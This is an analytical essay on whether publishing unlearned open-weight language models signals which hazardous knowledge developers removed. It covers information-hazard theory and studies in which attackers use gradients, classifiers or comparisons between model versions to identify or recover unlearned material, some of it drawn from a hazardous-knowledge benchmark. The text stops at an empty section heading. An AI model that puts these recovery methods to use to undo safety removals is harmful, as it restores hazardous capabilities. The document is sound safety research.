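# Whether releasing unlearned open-weight models reveals which knowledge developers consider hazardous

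## Unlearning, open weights and the two sides of the dispute

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Most research on it has concerned privacy, where the task is to remove a person's data from a model on request. More recently, researchers have applied it to safety. Before releasing a language model, a developer can try to remove knowledge that might help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network.

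When a developer publishes an unlearned model for anyone to download, the choice of what to remove may show outsiders which knowledge the developer considers hazardous. Critics worry that an adversary who can see what is missing will learn which topics are worth pursuing. Defenders answer that lists of dangerous agents and techniques are already public, and that the unmodified model usually is too. Few people have debated this in print, and most of the relevant evidence comes from work with other aims.

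### Refusal, filtering and unlearning

Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well across a very large collection. They can intervene at several points to keep hazardous information out of its answers.

The most common safeguard is to train the finished model to refuse dangerous questions, which doesn't remove the knowledge from the model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used public test of hazardous knowledge, described this training as the primary safeguard and noted that adversaries can bypass it.

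Data filtering removes chosen material from the training collection before the model learns anything. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats. Their software flagged any document with two or more matches to a list of key terms. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training collection. A milder version, used in the last phase of training, passed flagged documents to a second program that restored the harmless ones. The resulting models did poorly on questions about the filtered topics and showed no loss in unrelated abilities, though they could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. At the AI company Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in a similar way, and accuracy on a test of harmful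 capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline. The appeal of filtering over refusal training is that, as EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post points out, a model that is ignorant of a dangerous subject is of little help even if it never refuses.

Unlearning starts with a model that has already learned the material. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) says the changed model should neither retain nor exhibit the knowledge in a given set of examples, and should perform the same as before on everything unrelated. Those examples are called the forget set, and a second collection, the retain set, represents the knowledge that should be kept.

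One family of methods runs ordinary training backwards. Training normally lowers a model's prediction error, or loss. Here the developer looks for weights *w* that make the loss on the forget set, L_f, high while keeping the loss on the retain set, L_r, low:

minimise λ·L_r(*w*) − L_f(*w*)

The number λ sets how much weight the retained knowledge gets. Without the first term, the procedure tends to wreck the whole model. Another family of methods pushes the model's internal representation of forget-set text towards random noise. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of the effect of this second approach comes from noise that appears when the model meets a hazardous context, and not from removal of the knowledge. An unlearned model may therefore be distinguishable from one that never learned the material.

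The dispute centres on the forget set, which amounts to a written judgement about what is dangerous. That judgement is hard to make well. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) objects that topics such as chemistry have no clean boundary between safe and unsafe, and that removing all of high school chemistry to close off one danger would probably go too far. Barez and colleagues expect developers to need several rounds of adjustment to specify a target. The critics' case is stronger when the boundary is drawn carefully, because the model keeps more useful knowledge and the gap that remains tells an observer more. If the boundary is clumsy, the model loses harmless chemistry as well, and the gap becomes a poor guide to what the developer considers hazardous.

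### What changes when the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people can modify such a model however they like, use it without oversight and pass it on irreversibly. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders see only their answers.

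The first difference that matters to the dispute is that outsiders can inspect open weights. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell which fact in a list of candidates a model had unlearned. An outsider with access to the weights nearly always could, but one who saw only the model's outputs did little better than guess.

Outsiders can also compare an unlearned model with its base model, the version from before the removal, since developers have often published both. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* treats this as a weakness in its own right, describing a leak that arises when people can consult both versions. A missing label may not prevent the comparison, because Casper and colleagues describe methods that reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights.

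A developer who decides after releasing an open-weight model that removing knowledge from it revealed too much can take down the download page, but cannot recall the copies people already have. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, had made it excessively flattering, it went back to the earlier version. It could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

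*The WMDP Benchmark* recommended unlearning as a promising approach for providers of closed models. Developers who release unlearned models with open weights are using the technique outside the setting its advocates had in mind.

Researchers have since recovered much of the knowledge that developers tried to unlearn, and *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025) questions whether unlearning has any real advantage over refusal training. If an adversary can undo the removal, releasing the model may still reveal what its developers consider hazardous without keeping that knowledge from the adversary. By contrast, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training, although not indefinitely.

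### The "Streisand effect"

People who make the critics' argument often cite the "Streisand effect". In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman for $50 million over an aerial picture that showed her house, which he had taken while photographing the whole California coast to track erosion. According to Techdirt's *Twenty Years Ago Today* (2023), visitors to his website had downloaded the picture six times before the suit, including two downloads by Streisand's own lawyers. Once the story reached the news, the picture drew nearly half a million views. Mike Masnick of Techdirt, a technology blog, coined the name on January 5, 2005, while writing about another legal threat over a photograph, in that case of a urinal in a beach resort.

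The picture was already public, but the lawsuit drew attention to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "attention hazard" describes the same danger for ideas that are already known. However, the lawsuit identified one picture among thousands, which anyone could then view with a click. The news that a developer removed knowledge of part of biology from a model is much vaguer, and acting on it would take skill, materials and time. I don't expect the analogy to settle anything by itself.

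The phrase appears to have entered the unlearning literature with Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, where it means something narrower. They worked with image classifiers, not language models, and split the training data D into a part to forget, D_f, and a part to retain, D_r. Their standard for success was that nobody should be able to tell the altered model from one that had never seen D_f. Formally:

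KL( P(f(S(*w*)) | D) ‖ P(f(S₀(*w*)) | D_r) ) = 0

Here S is the procedure that scrubs the weights, f is any measurement an attacker might make, and S₀ is a comparison procedure that does not use D_f. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, so a value of zero means the measurement reveals nothing about D_f.

By this standard, a model can forget too much. In one experiment, the task was to forget a hundred photographs of one celebrity while keeping the rest. A model trained without those hundred got only about 15% of them wrong, because it had learned the face from other pictures. A crude method that blocked the answer got all of them wrong. Retraining on random labels left a different trace, with the model's confidence on the forgotten images clustered around the level of guessing. Golatkar and colleagues called this a Streisand effect,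 because the attempt to remove the images made them easier for an attacker to identify.

Golatkar and colleagues' finding concerns whether a removal can be detected, not whether anyone would care about it. But their way of measuring leaks also applies to hazardous knowledge. They count only the *additional* information that an attacker gets from the weights. If all the training images are faces, anyone can guess that the forgotten ones had two eyes, so that guess doesn't count as a leak. Likewise, a release reveals a developer's view of hazards only to the extent that observers learn something about that view that wasn't already public.

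The closest published statement of the critics' worry seems to come from Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025). In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, the conference version of the FUMA study, they warn that identifying unlearned items may expose "the internal policies of model creators". They class this as a privacy risk and measure how often identification succeeds, which doesn't show what an adversary would do next.

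### The argument in four steps

A critic who argues against unlearning because it leaves a visible gap relies on four claims, all of which must be true.

1. Outsiders can see the removal.
2. It reveals something about what the developer considers hazardous that was not already public.
3. Adversaries notice this and act on it.
4. The resulting harm exceeds the harm that the removal prevents.

A rough inequality shows how the claims fit together. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be the probabilities of the first three, each given the ones before it. Let H be the harm if all three hold, and B the harm that the removal prevents. The critic needs

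p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × H > B

If each probability were one half, H would have to be more than eight times B. Nobody has measured these quantities, and the numbers only illustrate how quickly an argument weakens when it depends on several plausible steps. Recoverability helps the critic because it lowers B without changing the left side of the inequality.

Assessing B requires a fixed baseline, and the natural one is releasing the same model with its knowledge intact. A critic who instead compares the unlearned model with no release is arguing against open weights, which is a different dispute.

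The four claims require different evidence. Developers' announcements and experiments on model weights both bear on the first. An announcement reveals the removal without any experiment, so experiments matter most where a developer has announced nothing or where the weights reveal more detail than the announcement.

The second claim requires comparing what developers removed with the hazard lists that official and expert bodies publish, at the same level of detail. Developers are already known to worry about biology, but their concern about a particular subtopic might be new information, and their concern about a single item is more likely to be.

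The third claim concerns human behaviour, so tests on models cannot provide evidence about it. The available evidence comes from historical cases and studies of censorship, and it is indirect because looking up a banned page is very different from planning an attack. Evaluating the fourth claim requires testing how well removals hold and estimating how much the knowledge would help a malicious user, and the estimate is much harder to make.

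### The two replies

Defenders who point to public hazard lists deny the second claim. They argue that an adversary learns nothing new from the release if an official document already gives the same priorities. This reply is strong when developers remove broad domains of knowledge, but it gets weaker as the removal gets more specific, because a list of hundreds of entries does not show which few a developer thought a language model could help with.

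Defenders who point to public base models deny the fourth claim. They argue that H is small because anyone who wants the removed knowledge can download the earlier version and ask it, so the unlearned release adds no new capability. But they thereby concede the first claim, since a public base model makes the removal easier to see. B also shrinks, because the removal prevents little harm while the original can still be downloaded. Defenders also assume that the adversary already knew what to ask the base model, whereas critics argue that the adversary would learn this by comparing the two models. To answer that, defenders have to rely on the public lists.

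The second reply is also not available to every developer. One who filtered the training data may never have trained an unfiltered version, and so would have no base model to point to.

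## What theory says an observer can learn from a removal

The strength of the defenders' appeal to public hazard lists depends on how much an observer learns from a removal beyond what they already knew. Most of the relevant theory comes from philosophy, biosecurity and computer security, and much of it predates large language models.

### Hazards that a removal could create

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards partly by how the information travels. Four of his categories bear on removals:

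- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, which create risk if they spread.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can create risk "even without a data-rich detailed specification".
- An attention hazard is the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data", which raises risk even when people already know them.
- A signaling hazard arises when actions "indirectly transmit information about some hidden quality of the sender" and this creates risk.

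An unlearned model poses no new data hazard, since the developer has tried to remove data from it. Publishing the forget set does pose a hazard, because it gives readers the material along with a judgement that it is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents they filtered out private as a precaution, although they worked only with proxies for knowledge about biological threats.

An idea hazard is possible but less likely. Bostrom points out that demonstrating that something is possible, as the first nuclear bomb did, can encourage others to replicate it. A removal shows just that somebody thought a subject dangerous, and an adversary gets an idea from that only if the gap in the model's knowledge is narrow enough to identify one.

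Critics of visible removal mostly have the attention hazard in mind. Bostrom argues that an adversary faces a "vast search task" because there are countless ways to do harm, and that anyone who points to the most potent ways shortens the search. If public discussion concentrates on defending against viral attacks, for example, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. Bostrom adds that hiding an idea can also draw attention to it, since people who notice the concealment have reason to think the idea is valuable. Readers often cite an al-Qaeda memo found in Kabul as a real case, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

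A removal can also create a signaling hazard by showing what the developer believes and perhaps that the original model did well on tests of the subject. Bostrom's examples of signaling concern reputation, such as people giving to the poor partly to look generous. A developer may likewise remove a subject partly to look responsible, which would make the removal weaker evidence that the subject is dangerous.

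Removing knowledge from a model is only partly comparable to censorship. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three reasons why censorship attracts attention: the conflict is interesting, the coercion offends people, and the attempt suggests that the information is worth having. Mainly the third reason applies to a developer who edits its own model, because this silences nobody and so involves little conflict or coercion. A visible removal seems closer to what the essay separately calls "counterproductive secrecy", in which people are ostentatiously secretive about their own information.

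### What "already public" means to different people

Information can be public without every potential attacker knowing it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the danger of publicising something depends on who might misuse it. People can share an easily discovered hazard widely if the only likely attackers are a few highly sophisticated groups, because those groups probably know it already or will find it. Publicising the same hazard is risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers, since many of them would never have discovered it themselves.

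Esvelt (2018) describes a case of this kind in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*. A laboratory assembled a virus from commercially produced DNA fragments. Specialists already knew this was feasible because others had assembled far larger genomes, but most people would not have made the connection. News articles then spelled it out. Esvelt also argues that each citation of a public hazard may seem nearly harmless but contributes to a tragedy of the commons. He deliberately left the citations out of one paragraph of his own article.

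These arguments weaken the claim that a public hazard list makes every later signal harmless. However, the news articles in Esvelt's case explained the danger in plain language, while someone studying an unlearned model has to notice the gap, work out its boundaries and guess the reason for it. The people most able to do that are also the most likely to have read the hazard lists.

The timing of a removal also matters. Lewis and colleagues warn that late attempts at secrecy can backfire, because a public argument over whether to release something draws attention to it and reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear most. A developer who publishes a model and later replaces it with an unlearned version is attempting secrecy late, unlike one who filters the training data beforehand.

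### Measuring the signal in bits

Information theory offers a way to state how much an observer learns. Take a question such as which subtopics a developer removed. Let *p* be the probability that the observer gave to the true answer before seeing the release, and *q* the probability afterwards. The observer's uncertainty about the true answer falls from −log₂ *p* to −log₂ *q*, and the signal is the size of that fall:

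signal = log₂(*q* / *p*)

The signal is measured in bits. An observer who rules out half of a set of equally likely candidates gains one bit. If the release makes the observer certain, *q* is 1 and the signal is −log₂ *p*.

The numbers in the following two examples are illustrations, not estimates.

An observer who expects a removal learns more from finding out that it didn't happen than from having it confirmed. Suppose an observer thinks it 95% likely that a developer has removed knowledge about biology. If the developer confirms the removal, the signal is −log₂(0.95), or about 0.07 bits. If the observer instead learns that the developer kept the biology knowledge, the signal is −log₂(0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

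Suppose biology divides into 1,000 subtopics and the developer removed ten. Nine appear on public hazard lists, and the observer correctly assumed the developer would remove them. The tenth could be any of the other 991 subtopics. If the observer considers these equally likely and the release reveals which one was removed, the signal is log₂(991), or about 10 bits.

The second example also shows how the two sides can end up arguing about different things. An observer who had no hazard lists and knew only that ten of the 1,000 subtopics were missing would have needed about 78 bits to identify all ten. The lists supply about 68 of these. A defender can therefore say, correctly, that most of the information was already public, and a critic can reply that the remaining 10 bits identify the one subtopic that an adversary could not have looked up.

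The measure counts surprise rather than danger, so ten bits about a subtopic that no attacker could use would do no harm. It also depends on the observer. Someone who had never seen a hazard list might have put the chance that the developer removed biology at only 50%, and would gain a full bit from the confirmation that gave a better-informed observer 0.07 bits. The same measure can describe an attention hazard as a signal that gives much more information to people who had not already thought about the subject than to people who had.

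### Domain, subtopic and item

An observer may learn that a developer removed a whole domain, such as biology, a subtopic within it, or a single item, such as one technique. There are few possible domains, and observers can usually guess which one was removed. A single item may be one of thousands of candidates, so identifying it can give an observer many more bits of information and leave an adversary with less to search.

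However, observers learn a lot from a removal only when it is both specific and unexpected. If an item appears on every official list and observers expect every developer to remove it, they learn as little from its removal as from the removal of biology.

AI companies already use a similar scale when they report safety tests. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts information from biological evaluations into three tiers to limit information and attention hazards. It recommends that developers publish the scientific domain. They may also name a sub-domain at a high level, or withhold it if the results are worrying. Fully specified threat models, which set out how an attack might happen, should go only to trusted experts, and the specific data used to improve a model's performance on biological tests should stay private.

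According to a footnote, developers may wish to announce that they have excluded certain training data, such as virology data. The companies therefore seem to consider it acceptable to disclose some subtopics. The brief describes its approach as preliminary, and the tiers are based on expert discussion rather than measurements of how adversaries respond.

### Why a gap is noisy evidence

So far we have assumed that the observer knows exactly what the developer meant to remove. In practice, the observer sees a model that does badly on some subject and has to guess why.

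One possible reason is that the removal spread beyond its target. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) describes a "ripple effect", in which training a model to forget some harmful answers also suppresses related harmful ones. But on 100 harmless questions related to the removed material, two models still gave detailed and useful answers 97% and 99% of the time. This was a small check of one method, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warns that unlearning may also damage desirable knowledge.

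Spillover of either kind reduces what an observer can learn. In the second illustration, suppose the model does badly on 20 unlisted subtopics, but the developer intended to remove only one. An observer who cannot tell which one was intended can still narrow the 991 candidates to 20. The information gained falls from about 10 bits to log₂(991/20), or about 5.6. That still shortens the search considerably, so spillover weakens the critics' argument but does not refute it.

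Developers also remove material for reasons unrelated to weapons. The interim report names privacy and copyright as original purposes of unlearning. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) notes that the legal right to be forgotten covers a person's influence on a model as well as their data. A regulator or a large customer might demand other deletions. These explanations fit some gaps better than others. A copyright claim could explain a missing novel, but it would be unlikely to explain why a model knows general biology and nothing about one branch of it.

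*Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (2023) notes that deleting training examples can lower a model's accuracy, leave it unchanged or raise it. An observer who relies on test scores may therefore miss a real removal or infer one that didn't happen.

Researchers may most often remove a particular piece of knowledge because a public benchmark covers it. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) tests the removal of biological, chemical and cybersecurity knowledge using the questions from *The WMDP Benchmark*. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model to refuse unless a special marker is present, but it uses the same benchmark for all its tests of hazardous knowledge. A researcher who removes whatever a benchmark covers adopts its writers' judgement of what is hazardous, so an observer who examines the resulting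 model learns what the benchmark covers, which is already public.

While writing that benchmark's biology questions, its creators set aside 122 that contained especially sensitive information and never published them. They then unlearned the public material from two models and tested both on the private questions. Both before and after unlearning, accuracy was similar on the private and public sets. A model can therefore lose especially sensitive knowledge even when its developer worked only from public material. An observer who found that knowledge missing would be wrong to conclude that the developer had targeted it specifically.

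### What developers believe and what is true

Even an observer who correctly identifies the target learns only that the developer considered it hazardous. The developer may be mistaken.

Lewis and colleagues describe a mistake of this kind in biology. In 2013 researchers reported a new variant of a bacterial toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement. An outsider could reasonably have inferred that the variant was unusually dangerous. Other laboratories later obtained samples of the organism and found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had also limited how many groups could check the claim or work on a treatment.

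An adversary who had followed that clue would have wasted effort, although the clue accurately showed what the researchers believed. A misleading clue lowers the probability that the observer gives to the truth, so in the formula *q* is smaller than *p* and the signal about what is actually dangerous is negative.

Developers' beliefs can still be useful to an adversary. A large AI company can hire specialists and test its models extensively, so its judgement may well be better than a small malicious group's. That judgement is most valuable when it draws on private evidence, such as a test showing that a model gives real help with an obscure task, because removals based only on the public lists repeat what those lists already contain.

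### When every developer removes the same list

Suppose all developers agree to remove one standard public list of subjects. Each developer would then remove an entry on the list whether or not it privately considered that entry especially dangerous, so the removal doesn't change an observer's estimate of the developer's view. This means *q* equals *p*, and the signal is log₂(1), which is zero. Game theorists call it pooling when parties with different private knowledge all act alike.

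*Exploring the Streisand Effect* similarly argues that someone who always censors reveals less with each act of censorship than someone who censors rarely. It cautions that a reputation for secrecy can itself motivate people to dig, but suggests that always censoring works better for organisations than for individuals.

A shared list protects developers only if they follow it exactly. If one developer removes an additional subtopic, observers can identify it by comparing the removals with the list. The addition may stand out more than it would if every developer had removed a different set of topics. A developer that leaves a listed subject in the model also reveals something, perhaps that it considers the danger exaggerated.

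The list also has to be public. If developers shared a secret list, removals would still not reveal any one company's private views, but they could expose the list. Accidental gaps would probably differ from model to model while the intended ones recurred, so each release would make the intended ones easier to identify. Esvelt proposes a private list for screening DNA orders, to which experts would add dangerous sequences without seeing one another's entries. That screening would run on servers its operators control, whereas nobody controls how often people question a model they have downloaded.

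### Weighing the signal against the harm prevented

A removal can have a real signal and still be worthwhile. Let S be the expected harm from the signal, which is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × H in the critics' argument. Let B again be the harm that the removal prevents, and let D be the harm that defenders prevent because of what the removal teaches them. On security grounds alone, the removal is worthwhile if

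B + D > S

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for assessing whether publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain little from a publication if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway or if they cannot apply it. People gain most if they are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it independently.

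Removing a subtopic from a model probably gives useful information to only a narrow range of people. Beginners who learn that the subtopic is promising still need someone to explain it, and the removal takes away an explanation the model might have given them. The removal does the most good among people like these, who depend on the model. Experts need less explanation but are more likely to know the subtopic already. The signal does the most harm among people between beginners and experts, who could pursue a lead without the model's help but would not have found it themselves.

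The benefit of a removal also depends on whether it lasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip safeguards from open-weight models, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls technical safeguards for open-weight models immature overall. B may therefore be small for the most determined attackers, for whom S is most worrying.

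Critics tend to leave out D, the benefit to defenders. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) treats the help a disclosure gives attackers separately from the help it gives defenders, since it can help both or neither. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) describes how public reports on weak defences at American nuclear plants exposed vulnerabilities but also helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Similarly, a visible removal could prompt other developers to test their own models for the missing knowledge, or health agencies to examine a neglected threat.

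Like S, though, D depends on the removal revealing something new. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that warning people is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. A removal that tells adversaries nothing new is unlikely to tell defenders anything new either. A surprising removal could help both, and which side benefits more depends on whether a defence exists and how quickly it can spread. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, but some viruses still have no vaccine. Developers can also inform defenders privately, so D should count only what defenders would not have learned that way.

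Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument, which researchers sometimes make, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. The defenders' appeal to public base models is similar. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every developer leaves an unmodified model online because others have done so, every removal prevents less harm than it could.

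This theory does not supply actual probabilities. Bostrom expressly declined to estimate how common or serious the harms in his catalogue are, and Shevlane and Dafoe list factors to weigh without assigning numbers. The calculations in bits depend on an observer's prior beliefs, which are invented in the examples. Real estimates would require knowing which subtopics potential attackers have already considered, how many attackers would examine a released model, and how often they would act on a gap. Famous cases of backfire are no basis for estimating how often attackers would act because, as *Exploring the Streisand Effect* points out, people hear about the suppression attempts that failed spectacularly and have no count of the rest.

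## Experiments on what released weights show, with and without an earlier version

When a developer removes knowledge from a model without announcing it, an outsider who downloads the weights has to work out whether anything was removed, and what. Researchers have tested both tasks, usually out of concern for privacy. Their results depend heavily on whether the outsider also has an earlier version of the model.

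### Finding one forgotten question

The most direct test is the FUMA study, which Deepak and colleagues presented at a conference in November 2025. They made 258 unlearned models from Meta's open-weight Llama-2 7B. Most had unlearned the answer to a single question about one person. An attacker received an unlearned model and a list of questions, and had to pick out the question whose answer the model had unlearned, without seeing that answer.

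In their manuscript, Mou and colleagues draw questions from two collections. One covers 200 invented authors, so the team had to teach the model about them before making it forget them. The other has 2,878 questions about 200 real celebrities, whom the model already knew from its original training. The attacker usually chose among five questions, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the harder version, all five concerned the same person.

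| What the attacker used | Questions about various people | Questions about one person |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% | 20% |
| Text of the model's answers, judged by GPT-4 | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| The model's prediction error on each question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Gradients across the whole model | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradients in the altered part compared with the rest | 99% | 99% |

A gradient measures how strongly small changes to the weights would affect the model's error on a question, and calculating it requires the weights. The team had unlearned each question by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. The best test compared the gradient in the adapter with the gradient in the rest of the weights, and it picked the right question for 99% of 101 models. With 1,000 candidates instead of five, it succeeded 98% of the time.

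In another test, on 30 models, the attacker had no short list and knew only that the question was one of the 2,878 about celebrities. The attacker narrowed the celebrities to three, then searched the questions about them, and found the right question for 90% of the models. By the measure introduced earlier, an observer who had thought all 2,878 questions equally likely would gain about 11 bits from this. Judging by text, with five candidates, yields less than 0.2 bits.

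The text result understates how much a model's answers reveal. GPT-4 judged only the 71 models that had learned about invented authors, because it might have recognised wrong answers about real celebrities. It therefore could not independently identify wrong answers. Someone who knows virology, or who has a test with an answer key, can do so much more easily.

Some of the models still gave the right answer after unlearning. One still correctly named an invented author's genre after 900 epochs (training passes) instead of the standard 600. So the gradients show which question the model was trained to forget, whether or not the training worked. That may be enough for an adversary who wants to learn what the developer considers hazardous.

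### From one question to a whole domain

The FUMA study included no hazardous knowledge, and Mou and colleagues mention the collection from *The WMDP Benchmark* only as a possible extension. Several of their conditions also made the attack easier than it would be in practice. Training on one question for 600 epochs has a strong effect on a very small target. The attacker also knew roughly where to look, since even the search without a short list was limited to a collection that contained the answer.

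The best test also relied on knowing which weights belonged to the adapter. A developer can merge an adapter into the main weights before publishing the model. The attack would then be more like the test that used gradients across the whole model, which identified the right question at most 40.5% of the time. Mou and colleagues expect their findings to hold for models altered throughout, because the size of the adapter made no difference, but they did not test such a model. They also used only one unlearning method in all their experiments, the one that trades off the two losses L_f and L_r, although they mention four in their abstract.

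Removing a whole domain would probably leave a stronger trace than removing one fact. When the team unlearned 20 questions about an author instead of one, the margin between the true question's score and the runner-up's grew about twentyfold. But an outsider hardly needs gradients to detect a missing domain. Anyone can give the model public tests of hazardous and general biology and see whether it does badly only on the hazardous one.

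A missing domain is therefore easy to see, but it is the least informative kind of removal. An outsider probably could not tell which subtopic worried the developer most. If the forget set contains thousands of documents from across a domain, questions from across that domain should show signs of unlearning. The FUMA results give no reason to think that these signs are strongest for the most dangerous subtopic. They could just as easily be strongest for the subtopic with the most documents.

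The signal is also limited to candidate questions that somebody has already written down, so testing cannot give an attacker an idea that is missing from the list. In Bostrom's terms, that makes an idea hazard unlikely. An attention hazard remains, because an adversary with a long list of half-understood possibilities could find out which one a developer had singled out.

### Knowing that a model was unlearned

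An outsider might also want to know whether a model has been through unlearning. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from their originals. The classifiers were more than 90% accurate even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed material. Larger models were easier to detect, so this figure does not apply equally to every model.

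This study did use hazardous knowledge. The researchers' conference poster describes removing the material in *The WMDP Benchmark* from models, then asking them both hazardous questions and questions from a general-knowledge test. The classifiers examined either the text of the answers or the model's internal activity just before it chose each word. Internal activity, which only people with the weights can see, revealed unlearning more reliably. A classifier trained on one model also worked well on others, which matters because an outsider would rarely have labelled examples from the model in question.

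These classifiers output only yes or no. A yes indicates that somebody removed something, which could be a novelist's books or a private person's address. It is also weaker evidence of unlearning than the accuracy figure suggests, because unlearned models are rare. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 modified versions of Llama-2 7B on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, as of July 2025. Suppose 30 of 3,000 models were unlearned and a classifier correctly labeled 90% of the unlearned models and 90% of the others. It would flag 27 unlearned models and 297 others, so a flagged model would have only about an 8% chance of being unlearned.

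*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* also shows that statistics from a model's output can indicate whether a particular question belongs to the forget set, which gives some evidence of what was unlearned as well as whether unlearning took place. As in the FUMA study, the outsider has to supply the question. A yes-or-no classifier for unlearning may therefore be useful in practice for choosing which models to question more closely.

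A model whose developer filtered the training data instead of using unlearning should lack this kind of trace. Outsiders could still discover that it does badly on a subject, but it would be harder for them to tell whether the developer left the subject out on purpose or simply collected little text about it.

### What an earlier version adds

An earlier version of the model helps with that uncertainty. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) tried to sort examples into those a model had forgotten, those it had kept and those it had never seen. They cite previous work in which researchers who had only the unlearned model's outputs could not tell forgotten examples from unseen ones. With outputs from both versions, Fu and colleagues sorted 95.6% of examples correctly in one setting, which used an image classifier. Most of their tests used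 image classifiers, though they also tested one language model.

Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, give a definition of what the second version contributes. They apply it to the question of whether an example was in the training data, but it works equally well for the question of which topic T a developer removed:

gain = I(T; old, new) − I(T; new)

Here *I* is mutual information, which is the average of the signal log₂(*q* / *p*) over everything the observer might see. The gain can't be negative, because an observer who finds the old version useless can ignore it. In their setting, Xue and colleagues prove that the gain is positive exactly when the removal changes the model's behaviour differently on the two kinds of examples the observer wants to tell apart. Unlearning is meant to change behaviour on the removed topic and leave the rest alone, so successful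 unlearning nearly guarantees a gain.

In the FUMA study, a simple comparison with the original model identified the person the removal concerned much more reliably than the specific fact. The unlearned model's prediction error was useless by itself, but the change in error from the original model identified the right question out of five 49.3% of the time when the questions concerned various people. When all five concerned the same person, the figure was 25.3%, not far above guessing.

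Comparing a model with its earlier version may reveal what was removed, even if the removal was perfect. In exact unlearning, the developer trains a new model without the unwanted data. This meets the standard of Golatkar and colleagues by construction, since the new model never saw the data. But that standard covers only an observer who has one model, not one who also kept the old version.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this case in a study that appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*. They trained two small language models on several collections of text, including one from *The WMDP Benchmark*, and then repeated the training with a tenth of the text left out. An attacker who knew the first half of each omitted passage tried to reproduce the second half word for word. For the WMDP text, the success rates were:

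| Versions available | Phi-1.5 | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained version only | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Earlier version only | 6.9% | 5.0% |
| Both versions | 19.2% | 7.5% |

These figures are evidence against the claim that an unlearned release adds nothing to a base model that is already public. More of the omitted text could be recovered with both the retrained and earlier versions than with the earlier version alone. The harm is clearest for private records, where the exact words matter. Someone looking for hazardous knowledge needs the meaning, which the earlier version may well supply on its own.

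The study also provides little evidence about the signal, because an attacker who has half of every omitted passage already knows what the developer omitted. Wu and colleagues repeated only the last stage of training, from the same starting point, so the two versions were more alike than two models trained separately would be.

Attackers with less information have had mixed success. In *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two models of about 1.4 billion parameters that classified short comments. Each had learned from 1,000 comments and then unlearned one. By comparing the weights before and after unlearning, they reconstructed 66% to 82% of the words in the removed comment on one model, depending on the data and the unlearning method, but only 15% to 47% on the other.

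In a separate test, Du and colleagues gave the attacker only a score from each version. With one way of scoring, the attacker correctly identified more than 27 removed comments per mistake when the developer had retrained exactly, a higher ratio than for any approximate method. With the other two ways of scoring, exact retraining leaked less than most approximate methods. Thorough removal does not reliably hide a target from someone who has both versions, and in some conditions it makes the target easier to identify.

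### Reading the difference between two sets of weights

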